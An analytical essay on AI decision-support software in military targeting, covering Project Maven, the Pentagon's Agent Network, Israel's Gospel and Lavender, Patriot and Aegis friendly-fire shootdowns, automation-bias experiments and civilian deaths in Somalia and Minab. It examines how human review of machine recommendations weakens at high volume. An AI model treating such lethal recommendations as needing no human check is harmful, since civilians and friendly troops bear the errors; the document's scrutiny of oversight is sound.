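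A large reduction in staff is still plausible. Cukor recalled that before such software, staff spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and only 3 per cent analysing it. If Maven removes most of the gathering, a much smaller team could do as much analysis as before. But the comparison does not show that 20 people can examine targets as carefully as a much larger staff, particularly if they use the time saved to process more targets.

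In 2024, Army leaders hoped that firing units could make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting decisions to reject targets. By March 2026, the head of the agency that then oversaw Maven was saying that the system could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. If 20 people divided those recommendations evenly, they would have 72 seconds to review each one.

### The 2026 war with Iran

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. CSIS says they used Maven to do so, and that the number was ten times what was possible before the system existed. By early April, the total had passed 12,000, according to U.S. Central Command figures that Manson cited.

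Manson is more cautious about the cause, and told Hendrix that the first day's total "doesn't have to be because of AI". Central Command has confirmed that it used a variety of AI tools and that they cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. As of April it had not named Maven, but Manson separately reported that Maven was among the tools and used both computer vision and Claude.

Her caution is sensible, because regional commands keep databases of targets for their war plans. Many of the first day's targets could have come from folders that analysts had filled in long before. The pace also depended on how many aircraft and missiles were ready. Software would probably make more difference later, when staff had to find targets that had moved. The totals don't show how many targets the software found, or what part it played in any one strike, such as the one that hit a school in Minab.

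Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of Central Command, wrote during the campaign that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". That statement does not specify how much of the evidence those people saw before deciding.

### The network of AI agents

On 25 June 2026, the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents for planning and targeting. An agent is software that carries out a task over several steps, such as searching databases and writing up the results, without a person directing each one. The Department of War (the administration's new name for the Defense Department) says in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* that the agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The partners include Palantir, the smaller company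 Lumbra, and the American commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe.

The department says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* adds that the first uses will include "predictive targeting" and that people will have supervisory roles. Under the announced plan, people decide on strikes (a human "in the loop"), but they may only supervise the searching and sorting done beforehand (a human "on the loop").

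Agents also change who starts the process. An analyst who queries Maven has already decided what to look for. An agent that scans continuously follows instructions someone wrote earlier and flags things nobody has asked about. At Baghuz, an agent with access to both drones' video might have warned the strike cell about the crowd, if someone had instructed it to look for civilians as well as targets.

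A Defense Department intelligence official outside the programme told Defense One that many offices were enthusiastically building their own agents, but that tracking each one's performance was a major challenge and governing all of them would be nearly impossible (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, 2026). Illia Pashkov, who runs an AI company, told the outlet that he had seen agents do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon. He worried most about confident agents working without a log of their actions or a person responsible for them.

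Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, argued in 2025 that language models cannot reliably do tasks that need more computation than they perform for each word or part of a word. This is less of a concern for agents that can work through a problem in many steps or hand the calculation to ordinary software. The official's complaint is harder to answer because even very capable agents need someone to check their instructions.

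More of the intelligence may also come from machines. According to an article republished by SoylentNews, the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said in early 2026 that Maven would begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June, and that no people would prepare or distribute these reports. If AI agents then draw on them, a commander could approve an option based on evidence that no analyst has read.

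### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's army has used two systems, Gospel and Lavender, in its war in Gaza. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco class both as decision-support software, alongside Maven and Ukraine's Delta. According to the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, which interviewed intelligence officers, Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender marks people as suspected members of armed groups. The outlets reported in April 2024 that Lavender had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, and that officers had treated its output much as they would a human decision.

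The army has acknowledged using Gospel to produce targets quickly, and says Gospel's recommendations go to an intelligence analyst. It disputes the account of Lavender, saying the system is a database for comparing intelligence sources and that analysts must examine each target independently. It also says it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one.

In both accounts, people make the formal decision. The accounts differ on what the software concluded and how seriously anyone checked it, and outsiders cannot settle either point without the army's records. If the reporting is right, Lavender's output was much harder to check than a yellow box around a vehicle, because a photograph doesn't show whether someone belongs to an armed group.

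### How influence moves without a change in authority

Software can affect a strike even when no one has delegated a decision to it. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) examines Maven and systems used in the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. The paper uses the term "distributed agency" for the concern that when people and machines produce a decision together, it is difficult to tell how much each contributed. This concern applies to advisory software as well as to weapons.

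AI software can also influence targeting before there is any target to approve. A vision model can label only the kinds of object it was trained to recognise. If it recognises rocket launchers well and fuel trucks badly, staff will see plenty of launchers and few fuel trucks, and the commander may attack launchers even though the written guidance still puts fuel first. To catch this, the commander would have to notice that fuel targets were scarce and ask whether the enemy had few of them or the model was missing them.

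Ranking matters most near the cutoff set by the number of available aircraft. Suppose planners have 200 targets but can attack only 40 tomorrow. A small change in how the software scores targets could move a bridge from 39th place to 45th, sparing it for at least a day. An officer reviewing the top 40 would see reasonable targets and no sign that anything was missing. Reviewing a few randomly chosen targets from below the cutoff would take little time and could reveal such omissions.

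Omissions are harder to catch in raw imagery because nobody can go through all of it again to find what the software missed. In 2022, an executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. People could die if the software misses a clinic or friendly patrol, whereas the attacker may lose an opportunity if it misses a target. A building without a blue outline may be safe to attack, or someone may have failed to update the no-strike list.

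Maven can also restrict the data each user sees according to their role and security clearance, which lets allies share one system without sharing all their secrets. But two officers looking at the same stretch of river may see different data, and neither may know it. At Baghuz, a common platform would have helped only if the strike cell and the air operations centre had permission to see each other's drones and planned strikes.

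The weapon that the software recommends can affect who makes the decision. If Maven ranks an artillery battery first, the request may stay with the army commander, whereas a jet may send it to the air commander, who has different staff and perhaps a different view of the risk. It is sensible to compare time, distance and fuel, but those factors don't show which commander best understands the situation on the ground. For example, a crew that has watched a village all morning might be a better choice than a crew five minutes closer.

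### Decision support or weapons system

The Pentagon has long maintained that Maven is not a weapon. Palantir says that its software does not make lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to a Reuters report carried by tportal (*Pentagon prelomio*). Officials also argue that clicking a button to send coordinates to a fighter jet is not the same as releasing a bomb. Probasco likewise calls Maven a decision-support system that helps soldiers decide faster within the Army's existing procedures.

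General Christopher Donahue, who led the XVIII Airborne Corps during part of Maven's development, disagrees. When Manson asked him whether Maven was a weapons system, he replied, "Oh, absolutely," according to Hvylya's *Absolutely a Weapons System*, which draws on Manson's WIRED article. As a weapons system, Maven would face stricter testing and oversight.

The Pentagon's main policy on the subject, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. As long as a person has to order each strike, Maven is not an autonomous weapon as Horowitz (2025) defines the term in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. But a weapons system need not be autonomous, so Donahue can be right without contradicting the Pentagon on that point. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t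 Need an Overhaul*, describes a lack of agreement even on what "autonomous weapons" means.

An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) reports the criticism that leaving the software "decision layer" outside the regulations is a gap in policy and a failure of accountability. It cites Ukraine, where software-driven drones carry out 80 per cent of strike missions, and concludes that the software is the real warfighting system. The example applies less well to Maven, because a drone's software can steer the weapon itself, while Maven's users send orders to a separate crew or battery.

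The critics have a stronger case on testing. Even a perfectly guided bomb will hit the wrong building if the software supplied the wrong coordinates and nobody noticed. The Pentagon could require tests of Maven's detections and rankings, in different climates and with realistic numbers of users, without classifying it as a weapon. Officials who argue that Maven isn't a weapon because a person still has to click must also account for Donahue's forecast that "ultimately all this stuff will become automated".

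## Automated air defences that shot down friendly aircraft

Air defence crews have shared firing decisions with software for decades, because an incoming missile may leave them only a minute to respond. Some crews have shot down friendly aircraft, and official inquiries have examined how the software, the crew and their headquarters each contributed.

### What the software does and what the crew does

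The US Army's Patriot is a ground-based system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. Each battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers. When the radar detects an object, the software starts a track, a running record of the object's position, height and speed. It then classifies the object, largely by how it flies. The system also sends a coded radio query, called identification friend or foe (IFF), which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. The crew see the result as a symbol on a screen, and the software can recommend what to fire at and when.

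A battery's crew choose between semi-automatic mode, in which they must order a launch (in the loop), and automatic mode, in which they can only stop one (on the loop). A higher headquarters may reserve the authority to engage, because it gets reports from other radars and knows more about friendly flights. But the rules usually let a battery defend itself without asking permission.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, this exception made the software's classification especially important. Patriot batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles and had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. They could, however, defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. A crew had no reason to shoot at an object that appeared on their screen as an aircraft, but they could fire at once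 if it appeared as an incoming anti-radiation missile. A wrong classification could therefore give a battery authority to fire that no commander had meant it to have.

### The Tornado, 23 March 2003

At 02:48 local time, a British Tornado bomber was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. It was at almost 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit it, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

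The battery's crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its system displayed an RAF Tornado as an anti-radiation missile flying straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no answer. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired, shooting down the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, states that the crew followed their rules of engagement.

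The software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado starting its descent met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. It also found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had covered missile threats in general, with little on Iraq's weapons or on spotting false alarms.

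The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the cockpit did not necessarily warn the crew of such failures. Ground staff had tested the transponder before the engines started. A British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft had logged no fault, but there is no firm evidence that the Tornado answered any query during the mission. Because nobody had reported a fault, everyone could reasonably have assumed that the transponder worked.

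The battery could query aircraft in Mode 4, which is encrypted, but had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor. They may have mattered less than that suggests, because a transponder without power could not have answered in either mode.

The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so it reached its battalion headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The inquiry considered that a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado, even without a working transponder. The air operations centre had tactical control of all air defence, while the land commander had operational command of the Patriots. Authority over the Black Hawks in northern Iraq had been split in much the same way.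 The planners who wrote the procedures for returning aircraft had not considered where the Patriots were or which way their missiles pointed.

American and British officials weighed the causes differently. U.S. Central Command attributed the misidentification to the transponder, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, and the defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The British account is more convincing, because the transponder fault explains why the Tornado did not identify itself but not why software mistook a bomber for a missile.

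The inquiry made 12 recommendations, including research into how Tornado transponders fail and closer coordination between airspace planners and those who run operations. The head of RAF Strike Command added that every aircraft should exchange an IFF query and reply with a control authority after take-off, and that the cockpit warning should work for every kind of failure. Britain could act on most of these by itself, but for changes to the Patriot, the inquiry could only ask British liaison officers to follow up what the Americans did.

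### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

Lieutenant Nathan White flew an F/A-18C from the aircraft carrier USS *Kitty Hawk*. UPI (2003) reported that, in his last e-mail home, he listed avoiding American Patriots among his main concerns. On 2 April, ten days after the loss of the Tornado, a Patriot shot him down near Karbala and killed him.

Two Patriot batteries mistook a US Navy jet for an incoming Iraqi missile, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The system had classified the jet as a ballistic missile, according to the Defense Science Board's account. The AI Incident Database's *Patriot Missile System Misclassified US Navy Aircraft* records that an operator then fired two missiles. The second battery's agreement would have looked like confirmation, but batteries with the same software and criteria can easily make the same mistake.

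Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*). Soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but the published summary did not specify which procedures or explain why the batteries had misidentified the jet. The Defense Science Board's public summary does not provide these details either. It also omits how much time these crews had and the state of their own links to headquarters, though it notes that some batteries had weak connections even to their battalion. The board's full report is classified.

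### What the Defense Science Board recommended

The board judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight clear successes and one probable success. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, so friendly flights outnumbered these missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

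With so few enemy missiles, even a very accurate system can produce a large share of false alarms. Suppose the software mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 flights, it would raise about four false alarms, alongside nine for real missiles, so nearly a third of all alarms would be false. A crew trained to trust the system would have no reason to expect so many false alarms.

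The board found that the Patriot operated largely automatically, which made sense against a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to skies full of friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also wanted better links between air defence systems, and safe corridors for returning aircraft. Above all, it wanted the military to fix Mode 4, which had already performed badly in many exercises. The board was "puzzled" that nobody had put enough effort into solving this.

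More operator control would probably have helped the Tornado, since a short delay might have been enough to prevent the shootdown. But an air defence crew that waits when the missile is real may lose its radar or be killed. Narrower criteria and working transponders would prevent some false alarms without requiring operators to doubt their screens in the last minute. These changes seem the better first step, though operators would still need some control to catch the remaining errors.

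The board also counted a third friendly fire incident, in which the pilot of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it.

### USS Gettysburg, 22 December 2024

The cruiser USS *Gettysburg* was in charge of air defence for the ships around the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The Houthis fired drones and anti-ship cruise missiles at the group hours after its first attack on them in Yemen. As American jets came back to land that night, *Gettysburg* mistook two F/A-18s for cruise missiles and fired at both. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the Navy's investigation.

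The two airmen in the first jet thought the missile was heading for a Houthi drone, until it turned towards them. They ejected before it hit, and rescuers recovered both. About a minute later, the crew of the second jet saw another missile coming. The pilot lit the afterburners and was ready to eject, but the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet. Business Insider reported that *Gettysburg* also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire.

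The ship used Aegis, an automated system that combines radar tracks and controls weapons. But investigators treated the shootdown as the captain's decision, which they called "neither responsible nor prudent" given all the information available to him. He had lost situational awareness, and his team in the combat information centre could not help him regain it. Crew members skipped steps that would have prevented the launches, and calls to cease fire went unheard or were ignored. The Navy has a code word for possible friendly fire, "Bittersweet", but Seck reports in *Five minutes of chaos* that commanders saw the danger too late to use it.

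The crew also had faulty equipment. The ship's IFF had failed intermittently throughout the cruise, and the people on watch did not know it was down that night, so they could easily mistake the lack of a friendly reply for a sign of an enemy. Link 16, the radio network through which ships and aircraft share positions, had been dropping out for weeks. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. A radar aircraft overhead was having radar trouble too.

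Poor coordination and reporting made both problems worse. *Gettysburg* had sailed with the carrier's group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had rejoined it three days earlier. Its crew took no part in planning the attack on Yemen, and the carrier and cruiser gave aircrews conflicting information. Nobody properly reported the equipment failures up the chain of command, although the ship was responsible for defending the whole group against air attack.

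The Navy's short public summary, reproduced in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*, mentions only three problems, none of them with the equipment: too little training together, a lack of "forceful backup" for the captain, and poor cohesion in the group. Yet a Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software problem was not limited to cruisers, and the Navy spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. The Navy also started 15 training initiatives.

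### How far automation was to blame

Automation contributed most clearly to the loss of the Tornado. The first error came from the software, and the air defence crew's training and rules encouraged them to act on it. The inquiry put much of the blame on equipment and procedures that the crew had not chosen. In White's case, the system misclassified the jet and soldiers broke the launch procedures, but too little is public to say which mattered more.

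The *Gettysburg* shootdown appears to have resulted mainly from human mistakes and poor preparation, with equipment faults making the mistakes more likely. The Defense Science Board wanted more human decision-making at Patriot batteries, but the *Gettysburg* already had a person making the decision. Requiring human approval would not have saved the jet, because the captain had approved the shot. He had poor information, and his team did not correct him. A working IFF display might have saved the jet.

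A missing friendly reply was misleading in both the Tornado and *Gettysburg* cases. A broken transponder or a broken receiver produces the same silence as an enemy missile. Crews can judge what it means only if someone has recently checked that the equipment works at both ends.

### Friendly fire in the 2026 war with Iran

On 2 March 2026, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during an Iranian attack. U.S. Central Command announced in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake. All six crew members survived.

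Fighter aircraft, rather than missile batteries on the ground, may have shot down the three US F-15Es. People familiar with the matter suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. If so, a pilot misidentified the jets, as in the Black Hawk shootdown. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, lists the three losses as friendly fire but gives no cause. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reported in September that public information still did not fully explain the misidentification.

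An American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. Central Command has preliminarily attributed the crash to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). The full investigation continues. The official findings establish that both incidents were friendly fire but do not show that an automated air defence system caused either.

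### Limits of the comparison with targeting software

Patriot's software applied written criteria to a small class of fast-moving objects. Investigators could compare the Tornado's flight path with those criteria, see that the criteria were too broad and explain how to narrow them. Software such as Maven applies statistical models, trained on many examples, to images and other varied data. If such a model mistakes a water truck for a missile launcher, there may be no single rule to correct. Its developers may have to retrain it and check that it has not become worse at something else.

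Friendly aircraft also carry transponders, though unreliable ones. A clinic or a family in a car has nothing similar, so targeting software depends on people to put the clinic on a no-strike list or notice the family. Mistaken strikes on the ground are also harder to discover. When the Tornado failed to return, its own air force investigated using the wreckage and flight recorder, but an army that bombs the wrong house in enemy territory may never learn of its mistake.

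When real targets are rare, both kinds of system can flag more false targets than real ones, even with a low error rate. If software searching a city of 100,000 buildings for ten headquarters is wrong about only one building in 1,000, it will still flag about 100 ordinary buildings.

Staff planning a strike usually have more time than a crew under missile attack, which should make errors easier to catch, but they have less time for each target as the number of targets grows. At the top rate claimed for Maven, a staff of 20 would have barely more time per target than the Patriot crew had to judge the Tornado.

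## Whether human reviewers catch a machine's errors

Keeping a person in charge of AI-assisted strikes protects civilians and friendly troops only if that person notices when the software is wrong. Researchers have used simulations, mostly with volunteers, to test how readily people accept a machine's bad advice. Evidence from real strikes is scarcer, because governments rarely reveal what the software showed or how anyone checked it.

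### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. An analyst shows this bias when they stop checking a model's labels, or believe a label despite clear evidence against it. Trusting software is not a bias in itself, since an analyst who accepts labels from a model that is right 99 times in 100 will usually be right.

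Relying too heavily on software leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, for instance by approving a strike on a water truck that the software has labelled a missile launcher. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the software gave no warning, for instance by not looking for a clinic because the map shows no protected site.

People can also trust software too little. In algorithm aversion, they reject a machine's advice despite good reason to think it better than their own judgement. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification in favour of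 their own mistaken judgement.

More accurate software can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who concluded that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Reviewers may therefore miss a larger share of a better targeting model's mistakes, even though it should make fewer of them.

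### Random advice about whether to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), volunteers played the operator of an armed drone. On each of 12 missions, the volunteer saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each. Each photograph carried a tick for enemies or a tilde (~) for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the volunteer had to remember which one it had carried.

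A robot then agreed or disagreed with the volunteer, who could change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. Volunteers had been told that the robot could make mistakes, but the researchers had programmed it to disagree in half the trials, whether or not the volunteer was right, and it did not analyse the pictures. Nobody told the volunteers how well they were doing. The researchers had shown them pictures of children and of damage from a drone strike so that they would take the task seriously.

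| | Students, in a laboratory | Volunteers, online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Correct before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed the identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Went against their first identification when deciding whether to fire | 61.9% | 66.7% |

The student volunteers almost never changed their answers when the robot agreed with them. When it disagreed, those who changed their answers had rated their initial confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who didn't.

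The robot's appearance mattered little. Students deferred about as often to a projected image as to a life-size robot in the room. Online, people changed 65 per cent of their answers when a plain machine disagreed in a text box, and 68 per cent when a humanlike robot disagreed. People may therefore defer just as readily to a label on a map.

There were only two possible answers, so the robot was wrong whenever it contradicted a correct student. The students' initial answers were right 72 per cent of the time, so the robot was wrong in about 72 per cent of its disagreements. Its advice in those trials was much less accurate than a coin toss, and the students had no feedback from which to learn this. The drop in the table covers only the disagreements, which made up half the trials, so the students' accuracy over the whole exercise fell by half as much, about nine percentage points.

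Holbrook and colleagues also did not include a human adviser for comparison. Unsure volunteers might have deferred to another person just as often. The experiment shows that people readily accept bad advice in a hard task, but not that they trust machines more than colleagues.

### Identifying aircraft, in nine countries and at West Point

An earlier experiment did compare advice from people and machines. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a suggestion, right or wrong at random, from an adviser described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing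 testing and training. Participants could then change their answer.

People with a little knowledge of AI relied on it most. Horowitz and Kahn estimated that this group changed their answers after AI advice 25 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

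These rates include people who changed a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure reliance rather than error. The 16 per cent figure is less certain than the others because few people were near the top of the scale, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. Among well-tested advisers, the human analyst changed more minds than the AI, but among advisers still in testing, the AI changed more.

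The survey dates from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. To look for automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the AI's suggestion against a guide to the aircraft's features.

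Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. Both figures probably understate how often people follow wrong advice, because they seem to count nearly every round with AI advice, including those in which the advice was correct. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, with AI advice in about four of every nine rounds, which would produce roughly 524 trials with advice, close to the 516 used in the comparison.

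The researchers also modelled only the rounds with wrong advice, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI. The estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, a gap unlikely to be due to chance.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias. The same counting problem makes this conclusion doubtful. If the total includes trials in which the AI agreed with the participant, someone who answered correctly and kept that answer after the AI confirmed it would count as having rejected correct advice.

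The researchers suggest that training explains the cadets' better result, but they do not claim to have proved it. The cadets were also much better at the task, scoring 77 per cent in the practice rounds compared with the public's 52 per cent, which is barely better than guessing. The model adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds give only a rough measure of skill.

Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was not, while the description made little difference to the public. Being more cautious without that assurance did not help the cadets in the experiment, because the advice was equally likely to be wrong either way. The same caution would be sensible in a real headquarters if the software's test record was accurate.

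People gave way to bad advice much more often in the drone experiment than in the aircraft one, probably partly because of the evidence they had. The robot disagreed only after the symbols had disappeared, so the volunteers had to rely on memory. In the easier aircraft rounds, the cadets could settle the question by looking at the picture. An analyst who can see a missile launcher inside the software's yellow box is in a similar position to those cadets. An officer who has to decide whether software has correctly identified a man as a member of an armed group may have little more to go on than the drone volunteers did.

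Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and ten are wrong. Reviewers who accepted bad advice at the cadets' rate of 8.3 per cent would approve about one of the wrong targets, while reviewers who accepted it at the students' rate of 58.3 per cent would approve about six. Neither rate predicts how reviewers would perform in a real headquarters.

### What volunteers cannot show

In both experiments the advice was wrong about half the time. A military system in regular use should be wrong much less often, and after hundreds of correct labels a reviewer may hardly look for mistakes. The experiments lasted only ten or twelve rounds, too short to show this effect.

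The volunteers also had to give their own answer before they heard the machine's. Maven's users see the box on the screen as soon as they look at the image, so they may never form an independent view. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think for a while before they receive AI advice, or giving the advice only on request. But their results suggest that answering first is not enough, since most of their volunteers abandoned their first answer when the robot disagreed.

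Real staff have advantages that the volunteers lacked. They can ask for another drone pass, consult a lawyer or call someone who knows the area. They may also know their software well, like the operators in the XVIII Airborne Corps who switched off an algorithm when they saw its accuracy fall. But extra reviewers add little protection if they rely on the same screen, as with the F-15 wingman over northern Iraq.

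Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Their participants were cadets, future officers who have not yet run a targeting cell, and the researchers recommend repeating the test with sergeants and with mid- and late-career officers. They could not measure errors of omission, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers.

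People may be more sceptical when the question is moral. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of advice on ethical decisions in the military, participants often doubted that a robot could understand right and wrong. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Some agreed with its advice but gave their own reasons. Participants were describing their own thinking, and they might behave differently in practice. Scepticism about a machine's morals is also a limited safeguard in targeting, where moral judgement depends on factual claims. A commander who would never let software decide whether a strike is proportionate may still accept its count of the people in a building.

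### Maven in Somalia

Airwars, a group that records civilian harm in war, has tried to find out what happened after Maven was deployed, in an analysis published jointly with The Intercept in November 2026. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examines Somalia, where the United States had been fighting the armed group al-Shabaab with raids and drone strikes for about a decade. Maven's computer-vision models arrived at an airbase there in December 2017, according to Katrina Manson's book on the system.

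According to The Intercept (2020), Airwars counts strikes and deaths from military statements, news reports, photographs, social media and internal documents obtained by journalists. The first three rows of this table come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the analysis. The last row follows from the first two.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
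|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum count | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The increase in strikes accounts for most of the increase in deaths. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than in the earlier period. The rise in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19 of the 54 additional deaths.

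The rise in strikes began before Maven arrived, although Maven could have contributed to it, because its purpose includes finding more targets faster. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019) reports that U.S. Africa Command conducted 35 strikes in 2017 and 47 in 2018. It also quotes Amnesty International as saying that strikes had tripled since 2016, which implies roughly 15 in 2016. On these figures, strikes more than doubled in 2017, when Maven was present for at most the last few weeks.

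President Trump had also designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" shortly before Maven's arrival. Before that, commanders needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have led to more strikes and more deaths per strike, even without AI.

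The numbers are also small. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31, so the difference between the two shares could easily be due to chance. The death counts are uncertain too. U.S. Africa Command said in 2019 that al-Shabaab had promoted false claims of civilian casualties, while Amnesty rejected the command's claim that there had been none.

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, the version in The Intercept, argues that there is no evidence for the claim by Maven's advocates that it reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair answer to the advocates, and Shabibi does not claim to have proved that Maven caused the deaths. But the comparison cannot rule out a benefit, because even more people might have died under the looser rules without the software. A better test would compare strikes with and without Maven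 in the same months and under the same rules, though the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

Bot Mutiny cites Manson's report that the first generation of models detected objects with under 30 per cent accuracy in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times under 10 per cent. These figures may not apply to Somalia, since developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone video from there. At such low accuracy, human review would be essential, and users would have plenty of reminders that the software made mistakes.

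A strike in Syria shows that a correct detection can still contribute to a bad decision. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor named Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

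If Barakat's account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle on the road, but someone still had to work out who was in it. The detection gave the commander another decision to make in the middle of a raid, and nothing in the published account suggests that Maven supplied the information needed to make that decision well.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials said at least 168 people died, including more than 100 children under 12, according to Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). Futurism's *The Military's AI Fever Is Leading Into Disaster, Critics Say* (2026) gives a death toll of more than 175 and describes two successive strikes, while Newsweek reported in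 November that about 120 children had died.

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. It had once been inside the base. Amnesty International found from satellite images that a wall separating the two had appeared between 2013 and 2016. Old records could therefore have shown the school as part of the base, although the wall had been there for about ten years or more.

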